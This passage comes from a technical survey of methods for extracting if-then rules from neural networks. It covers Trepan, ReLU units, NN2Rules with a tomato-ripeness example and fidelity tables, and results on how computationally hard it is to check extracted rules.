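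Every rule is correct wherever it applies, so the uncovered 15.6% is the share for which the rules give no answer, not an error rate. For a safety question, a missing answer is better than a wrong one, because an operator can treat every uncovered position as unsafe.

The method may also fail to prove some correct rules, because each linear program covers only one layer of weights, so the ranges can include combinations of hidden outputs that no input produces. It is slow too, since each attempt to widen a rule requires many linear programs.

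### Ignoring the hidden units

Craven and Shavlik's Trepan needs no assumption about hidden units because it uses only the network's outputs. On the four-input network, the outputs for all 16 inputs are enough to find the rule "at least 2 of 4", but the extracted tree can't show that one hidden unit handles x1 and x2 while the other handles x3 and x4. A network with a single threshold unit and four equal weights could give the same outputs, and Trepan could not distinguish the two.

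That matters to someone who wants to know what a unit has learned, or which units could be removed, as in Tsukimoto's exclusive-or network, but not to someone who only wants to predict the network's answers.

### Units with no upper limit

The on-off assumption has no basis for ReLU units, which most modern networks use. A ReLU unit outputs 0 when its input is below the threshold and the excess when it is above, so "on" could mean 0.1 or 50. If the link to the next unit has a weight of 2, that unit receives 0.2 or 100, and a rule that records only "on" doesn't distinguish between them. Steepening doesn't help, because it only changes the scale of the output.

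A ReLU unit, though, is simple to describe because it is either inactive, with an output of 0, or active, with an output that is a linear function of its inputs. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) attaches that linear function to each rule where earlier methods would record "on".

Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. Each property sets one input to 1, which contributes the following amounts:

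| | Red | Yellow | Small | Medium | Big | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Second hidden unit | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A big red tomato gives both hidden units a sum of 6, so each outputs 1. The output unit adds these to get 2, which exceeds its threshold of 1. A small red tomato gives both hidden units a sum of exactly 5, so each outputs 0. Working through the other cases gives the rule "ripe if red and either medium or big".

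The hidden units in this small example happen to output only 0 or 1. In a larger network, an active unit's output can vary, so NN2Rules passes the linear functions to the next layer. For each unit in that layer, it combines the conditions from the units below and adds up their linear functions, each multiplied by its weight. It then divides the inputs again according to whether the new sum exceeds the threshold. The network's final output depends only on whether the sum exceeds the threshold, so at that point the method can drop the linear functions and keep the conditions.

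No step rounds a value, so the full set of rules gives the network's answer on every allowed input. Lal and Mithal tested this on networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units. They also tried a shorter list that kept only the rules covering at least one training example, and a simple version of Trepan that learned only from the training examples:

| Data set | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity of simple Trepan |
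|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The full lists are exact, but two of them are too long to read. The 12,802 rules for the income data simplify little, since memorising every different positive case in the training set would take only 1,793 rules, although those could not classify new cases. Part of the length comes from requiring every rule to use the attributes in the same order, which speeds up the calculation but splits some general rules into several narrower ones.

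The short lists are more practical, but they can fail to reproduce the network's mistakes. On the nursery data, the short list agreed with the network on only 53.1% of the test examples that the network got wrong, compared with 87.5% for Trepan. The full list agreed with the network on all of them, which makes it more useful for finding out why a network fails.

NN2Rules also requires every input to have a fixed list of possible values. Lal and Mithal divided numbers such as age into three ranges before training, so the networks never received the exact numbers. They say the method accepts sigmoid hidden units too, but it assumes these are approximately on or off, so the rules are no longer guaranteed to be exact for networks that use them.

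### How hard is it to check a rule?

Extracting rules with an approximate method and then checking each one against the network would take less computation. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard this checking is. Wurm defines a rule as holding only if it is true for every possible input, so high fidelity on a test set is not enough.

Wurm proves that checking a rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A single counterexample shows that a rule is false, and it is easy to confirm once found. But no known method can always find a counterexample, or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the rule. Such a method would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result doesn't prove that checking must take exponential time, and particular networks may be easy to check.

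Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a ReLU network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which can be satisfied in up to three ways. The network's output reaches 1 only if all the conditions are satisfied. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method for checking simple rules like this one would also solve 3SAT quickly.

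Checking rules is also co-NP-complete for Boolean networks, which Wurm defines as networks of threshold units whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. Treating units as switches makes the rules for a single unit easier to find, but checking rules for a network of many units is still hard in the worst case.

A computer can check a rule for a Boolean network with ten inputs by trying all 1,024 input combinations, but a ReLU network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many. For a ReLU network, one can instead check the rule separately for each pattern of active and inactive hidden units. Within each pattern the network is linear, so linear programming can quickly find a counterexample or show that there is none. With nine hidden units, as in Lal and Mithal's networks, there are at most 512 patterns, but each extra unit can double the number.

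Wurm's results do not directly cover sigmoid networks. The logistic function contains an exponential, so one would first have to decide how precisely the network computes it. Thrun's method can prove rules for sigmoid networks, but a rule may be true even if the method fails to prove it.

Even with a perfect checker, there would be a limit to what rules can describe. Wurm also proves that no finite set of ordinary if-then or M-of-N rules can fully determine the outputs of a ReLU network with real-valued inputs, unless the network always gives the same output. Such rules only restrict the output to certain values within certain regions. Wherever the output varies within a region, one can alter the network slightly, using only output values that already occur there, without breaking any rule. NN2Rules can be exact because it predicts only a yes-or-no answer and its inputs have a finite number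 of possible combinations.
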